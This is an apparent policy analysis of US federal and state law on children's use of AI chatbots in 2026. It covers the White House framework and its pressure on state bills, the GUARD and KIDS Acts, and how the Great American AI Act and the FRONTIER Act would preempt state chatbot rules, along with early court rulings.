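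### What the March 2026 framework would leave to states

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a four-page set of recommendations to Congress, begins with children. It asks Congress to set requirements for AI services that minors are likely to use. These services would need features that reduce the risks of self-harm and sexual exploitation, tools for parents to manage privacy, screen time and content, and "commercially reasonable" age assurance. The framework's example of age assurance is a parent vouching for a child's age, which is less intrusive than checking everyone's ID. The framework also asks Congress to affirm that existing limits on collecting children's data for model training apply to AI.

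The framework is less favourable to strict state laws. It warns Congress against "ambiguous standards about permissible content" and open-ended liability. Companies would readily describe New York's ban on flattery in those terms. The framework also says states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", because development crosses state lines and affects national security, and should not penalise developers for what third parties unlawfully do with their models.

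The framework would preserve states' "generally applicable laws protecting children", and gives bans on child sexual abuse material as an example. A generally applicable law, such as negligence law, covers everyone, whatever technology they use. California's SB 243 and New York's S9051 apply only to chatbots, so on a strict reading the framework does not protect them. Congress could preempt them if it thought their burdens "undue".

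A looser reading is possible. Another passage would preserve the states' power to enforce general laws, "including particular laws to protect children", and a state could argue that a chatbot statute is one of those laws. The order also supports the looser reading, since it forbade the advisers to propose preempting state AI laws on child safety, and under the strict reading they did so anyway. Still, a state can't rely on either reading, because only a statute would have legal force and Congress could word it differently.

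### Pressure on the states

Utah provides the clearest evidence of how the administration treats child-safety bills. On February 12, 2026, the White House sent legislators there a one-sentence memo on HB 286, which would have made large developers publish child protection plans. *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) called it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration’s AI Agenda". The memo contained no legal argument and suggested no amendment.

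Representative Doug Fiefia, who sponsored HB 286, had told a committee that the bill wouldn't touch development or micromanage algorithms, as Cabrera (2026) reports in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*. The speaker of the Utah House nevertheless said he could understand the administration's concerns, and mentioned national security. He promised to move ahead with Fiefia's other bill, on companion chatbots, which would have banned content promoting suicide or self-harm in conversations with minors. That bill passed the House while HB 286 stalled, but Utah did not end up with a companion-chatbot law.

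Governor Spencer Cox made a similar distinction. According to KUER (2026), he was willing to treat model development as part of the competition with China, but said he would get involved once companies started selling sexualised chatbots to children in his state.

Bills in Tennessee and Nebraska similarly began as transparency rules for AI developers. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that legislators cut both back to chatbots in the spring after White House officials contacted them. Tennessee's bill had also included protections for younger users. Its sponsor, Senator Ken Yager, told a committee that he had amended it "at the suggestion of the White House" after a phone call that morning, and that it now regulated "only chatbots".

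Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, describes a Missouri bill from Senator Joe Nicola, a Republican, that would have held owners and operators responsible for harms caused by their AI systems. Two fellow Republicans stalled it because they feared losing federal broadband funds. Mitchell puts the money at almost $90 million, while MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* gives $900 million. Nicola replied that Texas had passed AI laws without losing anything. A White House official told him that the bill was too broad and some of its penalties too steep, and he was soon on his eleventh draft.

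Florida is the hardest case to reconcile with the promise to leave child-safety laws alone. The Journal's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* says Governor Ron DeSantis's AI bill would have given parents control over their children's access to companion chatbots. Mitchell reports that the White House contacted the speaker of the Florida House about opposing the bill. The House then refused to advance it, and the speaker said Trump had made clear that the federal government should be in charge. The bill also covered other subjects, so the objection may have had nothing to do with children, but the parental controls failed with the rest of the bill.

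A White House official told NPR that the administration has never told a state it cannot enact child safety protections, but did not specifically address the Utah memo (*Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI*, 2026). This fits bills limited to companion chatbots, which MultiState says the administration has let proceed. It is hard to accept for HB 286. Child protection plans were a central part of that bill, and by calling it "unfixable" the White House left Fiefia no way to keep them. The White House seems fairly unlikely to oppose a protection for children in a bill about chatbots, but much more likely to oppose one in a bill about AI developers.

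### The two bills that have gone furthest

The GUARD Act, the strictest of the leading bills in Congress, would ban AI companions for minors. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in October 2025. *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office, says companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicited them to harm themselves. The bill would also require chatbots to disclose that they are not human and have no professional credentials.

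The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on April 30, 2026. Medill, the news service of Northwestern University's journalism school, reports that the vote was 22–0 and that every chatbot would have to verify its users' ages. This would apply to adults too, even for tasks such as getting help with a spreadsheet. Civil liberties and privacy groups object that the language is too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

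The criminal penalties are a stronger reason for caution than the inconvenience to adults. The law firm Covington explains that the bill's prohibitions apply to companies that act knowingly or with reckless disregard. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known, serious risk, so a company's own safety tests could become evidence against it, as with Tennessee's original bill. Fear of prosecution could also lead companies to make their chatbots refuse every conversation about suicide.

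The House took a milder approach. On June 29, 2026, it passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, or KIDS Act, a package on children's online safety that includes a chatbot section called the SAFE BOTs Act. The vote was 267–117, 11 votes more than the two-thirds majority the procedure required. The Congressional Record (2026) prints the full text.

Under that section, a chatbot could not tell a minor that it is a licensed professional. It would have to disclose that it is AI at the start of the first conversation and whenever the minor asks, and give crisis hotline details whenever the minor brings up suicide. Companies would also need reasonable policies to suggest a break after three uninterrupted hours, and to address sexual exploitation, gambling, drugs, tobacco and alcohol.

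| | GUARD Act | SAFE BOTs Act, in the KIDS Act |
|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbots | Banned for minors | Allowed |
| Self-harm | A crime for a company if its chatbot solicits it from a minor | Hotline details when a minor raises suicide |
| Who is a minor | Anyone under 18 | Anyone under 17 |
| Age checks | For all chatbot users | Not expressly required |
| Enforcement | U.S. and state attorneys general | FTC and state attorneys general |
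| State law | States may add protections | Displaced only where it conflicts; stronger protections survive |
| Last recorded step | On the Senate calendar, May 11, 2026 | Sent to a Senate committee, July 13, 2026 |

The House rules add little in states that already have chatbot laws. They don't ban chatbots from encouraging self-harm, and they don't mention eating disorders, so they would do nothing for a girl who says she wants to stop eating unless she also mentioned suicide. They don't protect 17-year-olds. They also exclude services whose chat function is "incidental" to their main purpose, and a social network with a built-in chatbot might try to use that exclusion. In the many states without a chatbot law, though, even a guaranteed hotline number would be an improvement for teenagers.

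The House bill is stricter than California's SB 243 on one point, because its duties also apply when a provider "should have known" that a user was a minor. The Congressional Research Service expects courts to ask what a reasonably diligent person would have learned (*The House Passes the KIDS Act*, 2026). Under that standard, OpenAI would struggle to defend leaving testers who said they were 13 in the adult version of ChatGPT. The research service also notes an objection that the same wording in another part of the package might make companies feel forced to check everyone's age.

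The FTC could seek civil penalties, and state attorneys general could sue for damages on behalf of residents. A state would have to notify the FTC before suing. It could not bring a claim under the act while a federal case over the same violation was pending against the same company, but it could still sue under its own chatbot law.

### Why the House and Senate disagree

The main disagreement is about a different part of the package, the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). The Senate's version contains a duty of care, which would require platforms to "exercise reasonable care" to prevent certain harms to minors when they design features. The House removed this duty and would instead require reasonable "policies, practices, and procedures" that address the harms.

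Suppose a video app's recommendation feature keeps showing dieting clips to a girl who has started skipping meals. Under the Senate's version, regulators could ask whether the company took reasonable care in designing the feature. Under the House's version, the company's first defence would be that it had a sensible policy on eating disorders and followed it. That defence might fail, but the dispute would focus more on the policy than on the feature's design.

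Senators Maria Cantwell and Blumenthal urged the House to reject its own package, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). They argued that two very different bills under the KOSA name would cause confusion and benefit technology companies. The Senate had passed its version 91–3 in 2024, but it never became law. In the floor debate, Representative Lori Trahan defended the House package as protections "built to last", unlike ones that courts would strike down the day they took effect.

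On August 5, 2026, the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved the Senate's KOSA, according to Hagen (2026), *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*. It was one of four bills the committee advanced that day, on subjects including addictive design and AI chatbots, as Law360 reports in *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Another was probably the Youth AI Privacy Act, the bill against training chatbots on minors' data, because the committee has approved an amended version of it. Several senators called the House package "toothless".

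KOSA was written for social media. The House version covers platforms whose main purpose is sharing user-created content and whose users can find and follow one another. ChatGPT doesn't fit that description, although Character.AI, where users publish characters for others to talk to, might come closer. The House's chatbot rules are therefore held up by a dispute that has little to do with chatbots. Congress could pass them separately, but sponsors often resist splitting a package because its popular parts help the rest pass.

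### A floor, and a possible trade

Both leading bills would let states add stronger rules than the federal ones. The GUARD Act would let states enact their own protections, according to Tech Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns for the bill. The KIDS Act would displace a state law only where the two conflict. It expressly preserves state product-liability and injury law, along with any state rule that gives minors "greater protection". Representative Frank Pallone, who negotiated the KIDS Act, called it "a floor, not a ceiling" and said he intended existing lawsuits against chatbot companies to continue.

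A bipartisan coalition of 44 state attorneys general still warned that the House legislation could limit their power to enforce stronger protections, according to PYMNTS. The final text addresses most of that concern, but companies could dispute what counts as greater protection. For example, New York's twelve-hour limit on using a child's health information keeps that information private, but it can also hide earlier warning signs from the chatbot. A judge might have to decide whether the limit protects the child more or less.

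A larger risk to state laws could come from another bill. In *Unpacking the scope of the KIDS Act*, Zweifel-Keegan writes that the House compromise came with expectations of White House support, possibly in exchange for future support for AI legislation that preempts state law. The article doesn't establish that anyone agreed to such an exchange. The KIDS Act itself contains no general preemption of state AI laws, but PYMNTS reports that many Senate Republicans and technology companies favour it and that Senate negotiators were expected to take it up again.

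If Congress made such a trade, the KIDS Act's savings clause would not protect the states, because it begins "nothing in this Act" and so limits only what the KIDS Act displaces. A separate statute that barred states from regulating AI development, as the Great American AI Act would for three years, could displace a state chatbot law that the KIDS Act had left in place. Child-safety advocates who accepted a trade would therefore need a second savings clause in the preemption bill. Otherwise they could lose California's fourteen behavioural limits and get only a hotline number and a three-hour reminder in return.

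### The other Senate proposals

Three other proposals had made less progress. One is the SAFE KIDS Act, S. 4855, which Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced on June 23, 2026. It would set up a federal framework for chatbot providers covering child safety, privacy and parental control, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). Curtis said one of its targets is unhealthy emotional dependence, a harm that the House rules do not cover.

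A month later, Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted introduced a bill on companion chatbots. News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) reports that it would require parental safeguards and stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children. The bill is closer to the state laws than to the GUARD Act, because minors could still use companion chatbots that met its requirements.

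Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act is much broader. NPR describes it as a large expansion of the White House framework, and Blackburn has said that Congress should now "codify the President's agenda". If her bill follows the framework on state law, it would limit how far states could regulate AI development, whatever minimum protections it set for children. Blackburn represents Tennessee and Hawley Missouri, two of the states whose legislators got calls from the White House. A source involved in Tennessee's bill told Mitchell that these calls had "sabotaged a lot of negotiation" with both senators, who wanted stronger standards than the House did.

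The GUARD Act has waited longest for a vote by a full chamber. Bill Sponsor, a legislative tracker, lists it on the Senate calendar since May 11 with no floor vote. The KIDS Act reached the Senate on July 13 and went to the Commerce Committee, according to Kaamel, a company blog. Bills that have not passed both chambers in identical form expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027 and would have to be reintroduced.

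### The FTC's inquiry

The FTC can act without a new law. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children, make money from engagement and use what children tell the chatbots. The commission used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It can compel companies to hand over their internal tests, which outside researchers can't do.

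The FTC appears to have published no findings from the inquiry as of early December 2026. It took almost four years to report on a similar set of orders, which it sent to social media and video companies in December 2020, publishing the report in September 2024. At the same pace, a report on companion chatbots would arrive in mid-2029.

The KIDS Act would have the National Institutes of Health follow minors for four years to assess the benefits and risks of chatbots, including their effects on loneliness, depression, self-harm and suicidal thoughts. But the bill doesn't require a randomised trial, so the study might not show whether chatbots caused any harm it finds.

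## Do these rules regulate the development of AI or its deployment?

Most state rules on what a chatbot may tell a minor regulate deployment, so they would probably survive a federal ban on state regulation of AI development, although rules on training would not. Strict bans on harmful replies are harder to classify, because a company may be able to comply only by retraining its model. Congress has not enacted such a ban on state regulation. The two House members behind the best-known version, the Great American AI Act, have since introduced a much narrower version, but the older wording could return in another bill.

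### What the June draft would do

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the act as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026. According to Bullock, Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would accept limits on state AI laws. Trahan wrote that she changed her mind after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with groundbreaking cyber capabilities. In a joint article quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the two representatives argue that AI policy will last only "if it's written by both parties".

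Under their bargain, the federal government would enforce new duties concerning catastrophic risk, which the draft defines as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from causes such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. These duties would not cover a chatbot that encouraged children, one at a time, to hurt themselves. In exchange, no state could make or enforce a law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model".

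The U.S. House of Representatives draft defines a model as a set of weights. "Development" means what a developer does to a model before its deployment, including setting training objectives, changing the weights, and judging whether the model is safe enough to release. To "deploy" a model means to make it available to be used, copied or combined with other software. If a laboratory trains a model in January, tests it in February and starts renting it to other firms in March, the work in January and February is development. A firm that builds a homework helper on the model in April is acting after deployment.

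Under the savings clause, states could still enforce laws of general applicability, and families could still use any existing common-law remedy, such as a negligence suit. States could also regulate "activities occurring upon or after the deployment of an artificial intelligence model". The draft's examples include laws on offering or using any product that incorporates a model, which seems to describe a state chatbot law well.

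The ban on state laws would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed it. Trahan's office says the deadline would force Congress to stay engaged. Laws the ban had blocked would probably become enforceable again, but a girl who was 14 when the act passed would be 17 by then. Bullock worries less about existing laws than about the ones the ban would stop states from passing in 2027, 2028 and 2029.

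### Who thinks the clause covers what

The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan reads the clause narrowly. Its guide says the draft would leave in place laws on AI products in use, product-liability claims, and general laws on subjects such as consumer privacy and child sexual abuse material. Trahan has backed chatbot rules for children in a separate bill, the KIDS Act.

However, the same guide lists California's SB 942 among the laws that the clause would preempt in part. SB 942 requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark the images, audio and video that their AI generates. A watermark is a feature of the output, and a company can often add one after the model has generated it, much as a filter can check a finished reply. If some of that law counts as regulating model development, a company could argue that a limit on harmful replies does too. The guide doesn't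 explain which part of SB 942 the clause would preempt, or why.

Bullock expects courts to look past a law's labels. He thinks the clause would almost certainly preempt several laws besides California's AB 2013, which covers training-data summaries. His examples include a Texas ban on developing AI systems that impersonate a child while describing sexual conduct, and Colorado's SB 189 on automated decisions. He is undecided about the chatbot laws that regulate operators, because companies might in practice be able to comply only by training or fine-tuning a model.

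In *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, Chilson replies that Bullock repeatedly writes "AI development" where the House draft has "AI model development". The two differ greatly in scale. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, but people build hundreds of thousands of AI systems a year, and probably millions. State laws often call anyone who builds such a system a developer. Under the draft, most of that building happens after the model is deployed, so states could still regulate it. Chilson therefore thinks the Texas law would survive, and that most companies covered by Colorado's law are not model developers. He accepts that part of AB 2013 probably regulates model development.

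Chilson is right about the text, and his correction matters a great deal for laws like Colorado's, but it doesn't settle the question for chatbots. Fine-tuning changes a model under any definition, so if a chatbot law forced companies to fine-tune, the missing word would not protect it. Chilson responds that operators can meet the existing laws with filters, settings and other tools outside the model. He also doubts that a court would say a law "specifically" regulates model development, even if it did require changes to a model.

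ARI takes the opposite view of the chatbot laws. It calls a rule that chatbots must not be capable of encouraging self-harm a development-level requirement "by definition". That is too strong as a claim about engineering, and it is awkward for ARI, which opposes the draft to protect these laws. If Congress passed the clause, a company trying to avoid a state's self-harm rule could quote ARI in court, and the state's lawyers would quote Chilson, who wants Congress to lead on AI policy.

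Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project goes further than ARI. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Haworth says the draft trades away existing and future child-safety laws "for nothing in return". It is fair to say that children get nothing in return, but whether the draft trades away those laws depends on how a court would decide what a law regulates.

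### A test of wording and a test of effect

A court could simply check whether the state law's text names and regulates the forbidden subject. Bullock's example is the CAN-SPAM Act, the 2003 federal law on commercial email, which preempts a state law only if it "expressly regulates" the subject that Congress reserved. Under such a test, a state law governing what operators' chatbots may say would not be preempted, even if every operator had to retrain a model to obey it, because the law's text would not mention training.

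The other approach is to ask what the law does in practice. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), federal law barred states from adding their own rules on how slaughterhouses operate. California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not stand or walk without help when they reached slaughter. (Bullock describes the pigs as inhumanely raised, but the ban did not depend on how they were raised.) California argued that it was regulating sales, which happen after slaughter. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the sales ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". Otherwise, the Court reasoned, a state could impose any slaughterhouse rule it liked by writing it as a ban on selling the meat.

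Training a chatbot corresponds to the slaughterhouse, and offering it corresponds to the sale. A company could argue that if a state may not regulate training, it may not do so indirectly by banning the sale of chatbots trained in ways it dislikes. Bullock predicts that courts would reason this way, and that they would probably strike down a law if companies could realistically comply only by changing how they develop models.

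No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so no precedent settles which test applies. Bullock considers it narrower than "relating to", which can cover any state law connected to the subject, and broader than "expressly regulates". He also concedes that the meat statute's preemption clause was broader than this one.

There are two other reasons to think an effect test would catch less than he suggests. First, the draft expressly preserves state laws on "offering" AI products, and a court would be ignoring that sentence if it struck down every such law that affected training. Second, the draft's findings describe its purpose as preempting state regulation "specifically targeting" model development, and a law can affect training without targeting it. For example, a rule that chatbots must not encourage children to hurt themselves targets the conversation, even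 if engineers change how they train the model to comply.

The savings clause can't settle the question by itself either. If it could, a state could forbid companies to offer any chatbot whose developer had not followed the state's training manual, and defend the ban as a rule about offering chatbots. A court would want a reading that prevents this without striking down every product rule.

*National Meat* suggests that courts could let states regulate how a product behaves but not how a company made it. California's sales ban in that case depended on the pig's condition at slaughter, so a slaughterhouse could comply only by changing how it operated. The equivalent chatbot law would forbid companies to offer a chatbot trained on children's conversations, however well it behaved. A ban on encouraging self-harm depends instead on what the chatbot does, and the company may use any method that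 works. This reading fits both the clause and its exceptions, but it gets weaker as the rules on behaviour get stricter, because a rule that only one method can satisfy is in effect a requirement to use that method.

### Idaho's law as a test case

Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act is the chatbot law that Bullock and Chilson both discuss. As Chilson describes it, the act applies to operators, meaning anyone who makes a conversational AI service available to the public. Operators must make disclosures, adopt a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts, take safety measures for minors, and provide account and privacy tools. The act "shall not create liability for the developer of an AI model" when someone else's service breaks the rules.

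Suppose a small firm in Boise runs a homework helper on a rented model, and a 14-year-old user writes that she wants to die. The helper has no crisis protocol and continues the lesson on fractions. The firm has violated the act, but the model's developer has no obligation under it. The act passes a test based on its wording, because it regulates the firm's service. It should also pass a test based on its effect, since the firm could have complied without changing the model, by adding a classifier and a fixed message with the 988 number.

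If she writes the same thing to ChatGPT, OpenAI is both operator and developer, so the shield doesn't protect it, because it covers only violations by a third party. OpenAI might well respond by retraining the model, but the same classifier and message would satisfy the duty to have a protocol. The duty to take safety measures for minors is the least certain part of the act. It would require changing the model only if a court read it as demanding results that filters and settings can't deliver.

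Idaho's act therefore supports Chilson's position. Even if federal law preempted one duty, the others would probably remain in force, because courts usually strike down only the preempted provisions. Trahan's office seems to expect the same, since it describes SB 942 as only partly preempted.

### Five rules under both tests

The table applies the June clause to five kinds of rule. The third comes from California's vetoed AB 1064 and the fourth from Tennessee's SB 1493 as filed. The conclusions are predictions, since no court has interpreted the clause.

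| Rule | Test of wording | Test of effect | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remind users at set intervals that they are talking to AI | Survives | Survives | A timer in the app is enough |
| Follow a crisis protocol when a user mentions suicide | Survives | Very probably survives | A classifier and a referral message are enough |
| Don't offer minors a chatbot "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm | Survives | Uncertain | Filters reduce the risk but can't remove it |
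| Don't knowingly train a chatbot to encourage self-harm, on pain of prison | Falls | Falls | The crime is the training itself |
| Don't train a model on children's conversations | Falls | Falls | Choosing the data is part of training |

The crisis protocol could become harder to defend if a state made it more ambitious. A duty to respond well to users who only hint at suicide is more demanding than a duty to refer users who mention it openly, but a layer outside the model might be enough to meet either duty.

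Under Newsom's strict reading of the ban on "foreseeably capable" chatbots, neither filters nor retraining would be enough, so the only sure way to comply is to keep minors out, which is a decision about deployment. A state could therefore argue that this ban, its strictest rule, is also its clearest deployment rule. The company would answer that it cannot realistically give up all its young users, so the ban in practice requires it to build a better model.

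The looser reading, which covers only failures that ordinary testing would reveal, helps the state more, because a company might comply by adding filters and instructions and switching to a safer model. California's SB 1119 is similarly at less risk of preemption than AB 1064 would have been, since an operator can choose "reasonable measures" that don't change the model's weights. New York's S9051 can't be defended this way and is more exposed. States that fear preemption have a good reason to copy California's wording.

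The training crime falls easily under both tests, although a prosecutor could still use an ordinary criminal law that applies to everybody.

A state has more freedom to adopt the data rule than the table suggests. Chilson lists a California regulation on using personal information to train automated decision-making technology among the few rules that probably regulate model development, and a ban on training with children's messages looks very similar. But Trahan's office says that general consumer-privacy laws would survive. A state could protect children's messages without mentioning training by forbidding every company, whether or not it makes AI, to use them for anything except the service the child asked for. A law that forbade only chatbot operators to pass children's messages to developers would be riskier because, although it regulates something that happens after deployment, its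 main effect would be on training data.

### When the operator is also the developer

The draft classifies acts, not companies, so in principle it shouldn't matter whether the same company both develops and deploys a model. Chilson points out that most companies building AI systems don't train their own models. But most children who use chatbots may well be using products such as ChatGPT, from companies that do.

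Under an effect test, the structure of the company could matter a lot. A small firm that rents its model can't retrain it, so a rule that applies to this firm can hardly be a command to retrain. It can be a command to switch suppliers, which may put market pressure on developers, but that pressure is very different from "specifically regulating" them. OpenAI can retrain its models, and often finds that the best method. To assess how companies can "realistically" comply, a court would have to decide which kind of company to consider, and Bullock's test doesn't specify one.

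The same rule could count as regulating deployment for one company and development for another, depending on timing. SB 1119 will require a risk assessment before an operator releases a new companion chatbot, and the House draft counts judging a model's safety before deployment as part of development. A small firm that builds on a model already available commercially would assess the risks after the model's deployment, so the savings clause would protect California's rule. A laboratory that puts a new model straight into its own chatbot would assess them before the model's deployment, and could argue that California was regulating development.

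If that argument succeeded, the law would apply to the small firm but not to the laboratory, which has far more young users. California would reply that it requires an assessment of a chatbot, not of a model's weights, and that the draft preserves laws on offering such products. California's argument is better, but the laboratory's isn't frivolous, and a lawsuit over it could delay the assessments for a year or more even if California eventually won.

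### Retraining after release

Suppose a company releases a chatbot in March, and in April a state finds that it encourages self-harm. The company fine-tunes the chatbot's model in May and releases the new version in June. The fine-tuning may look like a post-deployment activity because it comes after the chatbot's first release.

The fine-tuning in May probably counts as development under the draft. A model is a set of weights, and fine-tuning produces a different set. Under the draft, whoever fine-tunes an existing model is the developer of the fine-tuned one, and the work in May came before that new model was deployed. A state law requiring the company to retrain would therefore regulate development, whereas a law requiring it to stop offering the chatbot to minors until the encouragement stopped would regulate an offering. The company might well respond to either law in the same way.

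A court would probably reject the argument that a state may regulate new training once a company has deployed any model. A state could base that argument on the savings clause, which protects laws on activities after the deployment of "an" AI model, since the company had deployed one in March. But every large laboratory already has a model in use, so states could regulate almost all new training and the preemption clause would have almost no effect.

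The preemption section's definition of "deploy" omits two limits that apply elsewhere in the draft, where deploying a frontier model means making it available to a third party, and lending it out for testing doesn't count. Without those limits, a laboratory whose staff use a model for their daily work has arguably made it "available for use" weeks before the public sees it. A state could then claim that the final safety tests happen after deployment and are therefore subject to state rules. The sponsors probably didn't intend this, and they could fix it by using the same definition in both places.

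The exception for common-law remedies would still let a family sue a company for negligently training its model, and a large award could push the company to retrain. Oddly, the clause would block a state statute on AI training that imposed the same duty, even though companies would then know in advance what the state expected of them.

### The texts that followed

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) names two other Republicans and two other Democrats as sponsors and describes the bill as part of the Great American AI Act framework. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23 and also to the science committee.

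The new bill no longer uses the distinction between development and deployment to limit state power. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks from frontier AI, independent audits, and incident reporting. The summary cites frontier-model safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as the kind of law this restriction targets. The bill would preserve generally applicable laws, rules on deployers and users, and "laws protecting minors".

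All five rules in the table would survive this version. Even Tennessee's original felony would, because training a chatbot to comfort people is unrelated to catastrophic risk. If a state law required safety plans for both catastrophic risks and risks to children, presumably only the requirement covering children would survive.

This is close to what Bullock had asked for. He argued that if the sponsors meant to displace only the state laws that their federal rules would replace, an amendment saying so would win over many critics, including child-safety advocates. But ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objects to the preemption of state safeguards and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

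The narrow clause also gives the White House less than it wants. The administration's March framework would keep states from regulating AI development at all, and a state law that makes some kinds of AI training a felony regulates development very directly. The broader wording may therefore return in negotiations.

A Senate bill could revive the dispute between Bullock and Chilson. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises a Reuters report on talks between John Thune, the Senate majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Their bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of some unsafe models and would override state AI laws. In September the negotiators had not yet published a text, so nobody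 outside the talks could say which state laws the bill would override. If it overrode only state laws on the bill's own subject, as in the FRONTIER Act, chatbot rules for children would remain in force. If it overrode state laws on AI development, Bullock and Chilson's dispute would resume. If it overrode state AI laws in general, even the three-hour reminder could be struck down.

Anthropic's proposal shows how easily the wording can go wrong. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the part overriding some state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement by the company's head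 of federal affairs, who said that a few congressional offices had wanted to see its ideas written as a bill.

Most of the criticism was about catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. In December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had not read the text and that the team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. Congressional staff often start from language that others have drafted, so a vague clause in a company's proposal can end up in a bill.

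### Wording that would settle it

Congress has several models to choose from, including Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 2026. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), the draft would preempt certain state AI rules but explicitly let states enact greater protections than its own. The KIDS Act has a similar provision for minors.

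| Wording | Example | Ban on "foreseeably capable" chatbots | Training felony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preempt laws "specifically regulating" model development | June House draft | Disputed | Falls |
| Preempt laws that "expressly" regulate model development | CAN-SPAM Act, for email | Survives | Falls |
| Preempt only listed subjects and preserve laws protecting minors | FRONTIER Act | Survives | Survives |
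| Let states give greater protection | Blackburn's draft, KIDS Act | Probably survives | Uncertain |

Replacing "specifically" with "expressly" would be the smallest change. It would protect nearly every existing chatbot law, but it would also let a state dictate training methods through carefully drafted rules on what operators may offer, an evasion the Supreme Court worried about in *National Meat*.

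Congress could instead write Bullock's test into the law and preempt any rule that companies can meet only by changing a model. But each case would then become a dispute between engineers, and the answer could change with the technology. A rule on recognising hints of suicide might count as a development rule one year and a deployment rule the next if someone built a better classifier in between.

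An exception for laws protecting minors is simple, and it works well in the FRONTIER Act because that bill's ban on state laws is narrow. It would work less well in the June draft. New York's 2025 law requires a crisis protocol for users of every age, and a company could argue that a law protecting everyone is not a law protecting minors. The exception might also preserve a state law that makes certain kinds of AI training a felony, if that law were written for children's products. One state could then control how companies train chatbots for users everywhere, which is the outcome the June draft's sponsors most wanted to avoid.

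A better repair to the June draft would distinguish how a product behaves from how a company made it. Congress could add that the section does not preempt state laws on how an AI product behaves toward its users, even if a company chooses to comply by changing a model. This would protect state requirements for reminders and crisis protocols, and bans on encouraging self-harm, while leaving Tennessee's felony preempted. A state could still set a behavioural standard so strict that a company could come close to meeting it only by retraining its model. The sponsors might accept that for products offered to children, since a company can apply stricter settings in one state or to one age group without building a second model.

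Congress would need to address children's data separately, because a rule on whose messages a model may learn from does not regulate how the chatbot behaves. It could preserve state limits on the use of minors' personal information, including in training. The burden on developers would be modest, since they would lose some data but could still train however they liked on the rest.

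## What have the courts decided about chatbot harm and chatbot speech?

The courts have decided very little. As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have found that a chatbot caused a young person's death or resolved whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech. The most important ruling, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, only let a mother's lawsuit go ahead, and the parties settled before trial. The Supreme Court has since limited what states may forbid a therapist to say. That decision could weaken some chatbot laws, though the case did not involve software.

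### Three kinds of claim

Nobody needs a chatbot statute to sue a chatbot company. Families mostly rely on product liability and negligence, and states on consumer-protection law.

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer is liable for injuries caused by a defective product, even if it was careful. With a chatbot, the alleged defect is usually in the design or the lack of a warning. In many states, a plaintiff proves a design defect by showing that the company could reasonably have used a safer design. If a homework chatbot keeps explaining fractions after a pupil writes that she wants to die, the safer design could be as simple as a classifier that triggers a crisis message.

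JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) quotes John McGinnis, a law professor who opposes strict liability for AI. He argues that courts see the injury but not the benefits spread across everyone else, so they could discourage systems that do far more good than harm. This is a fair objection to liability for every bad reply, but it has less force where the plaintiff must show a better design, because the court must then consider what users would lose with the safer version.

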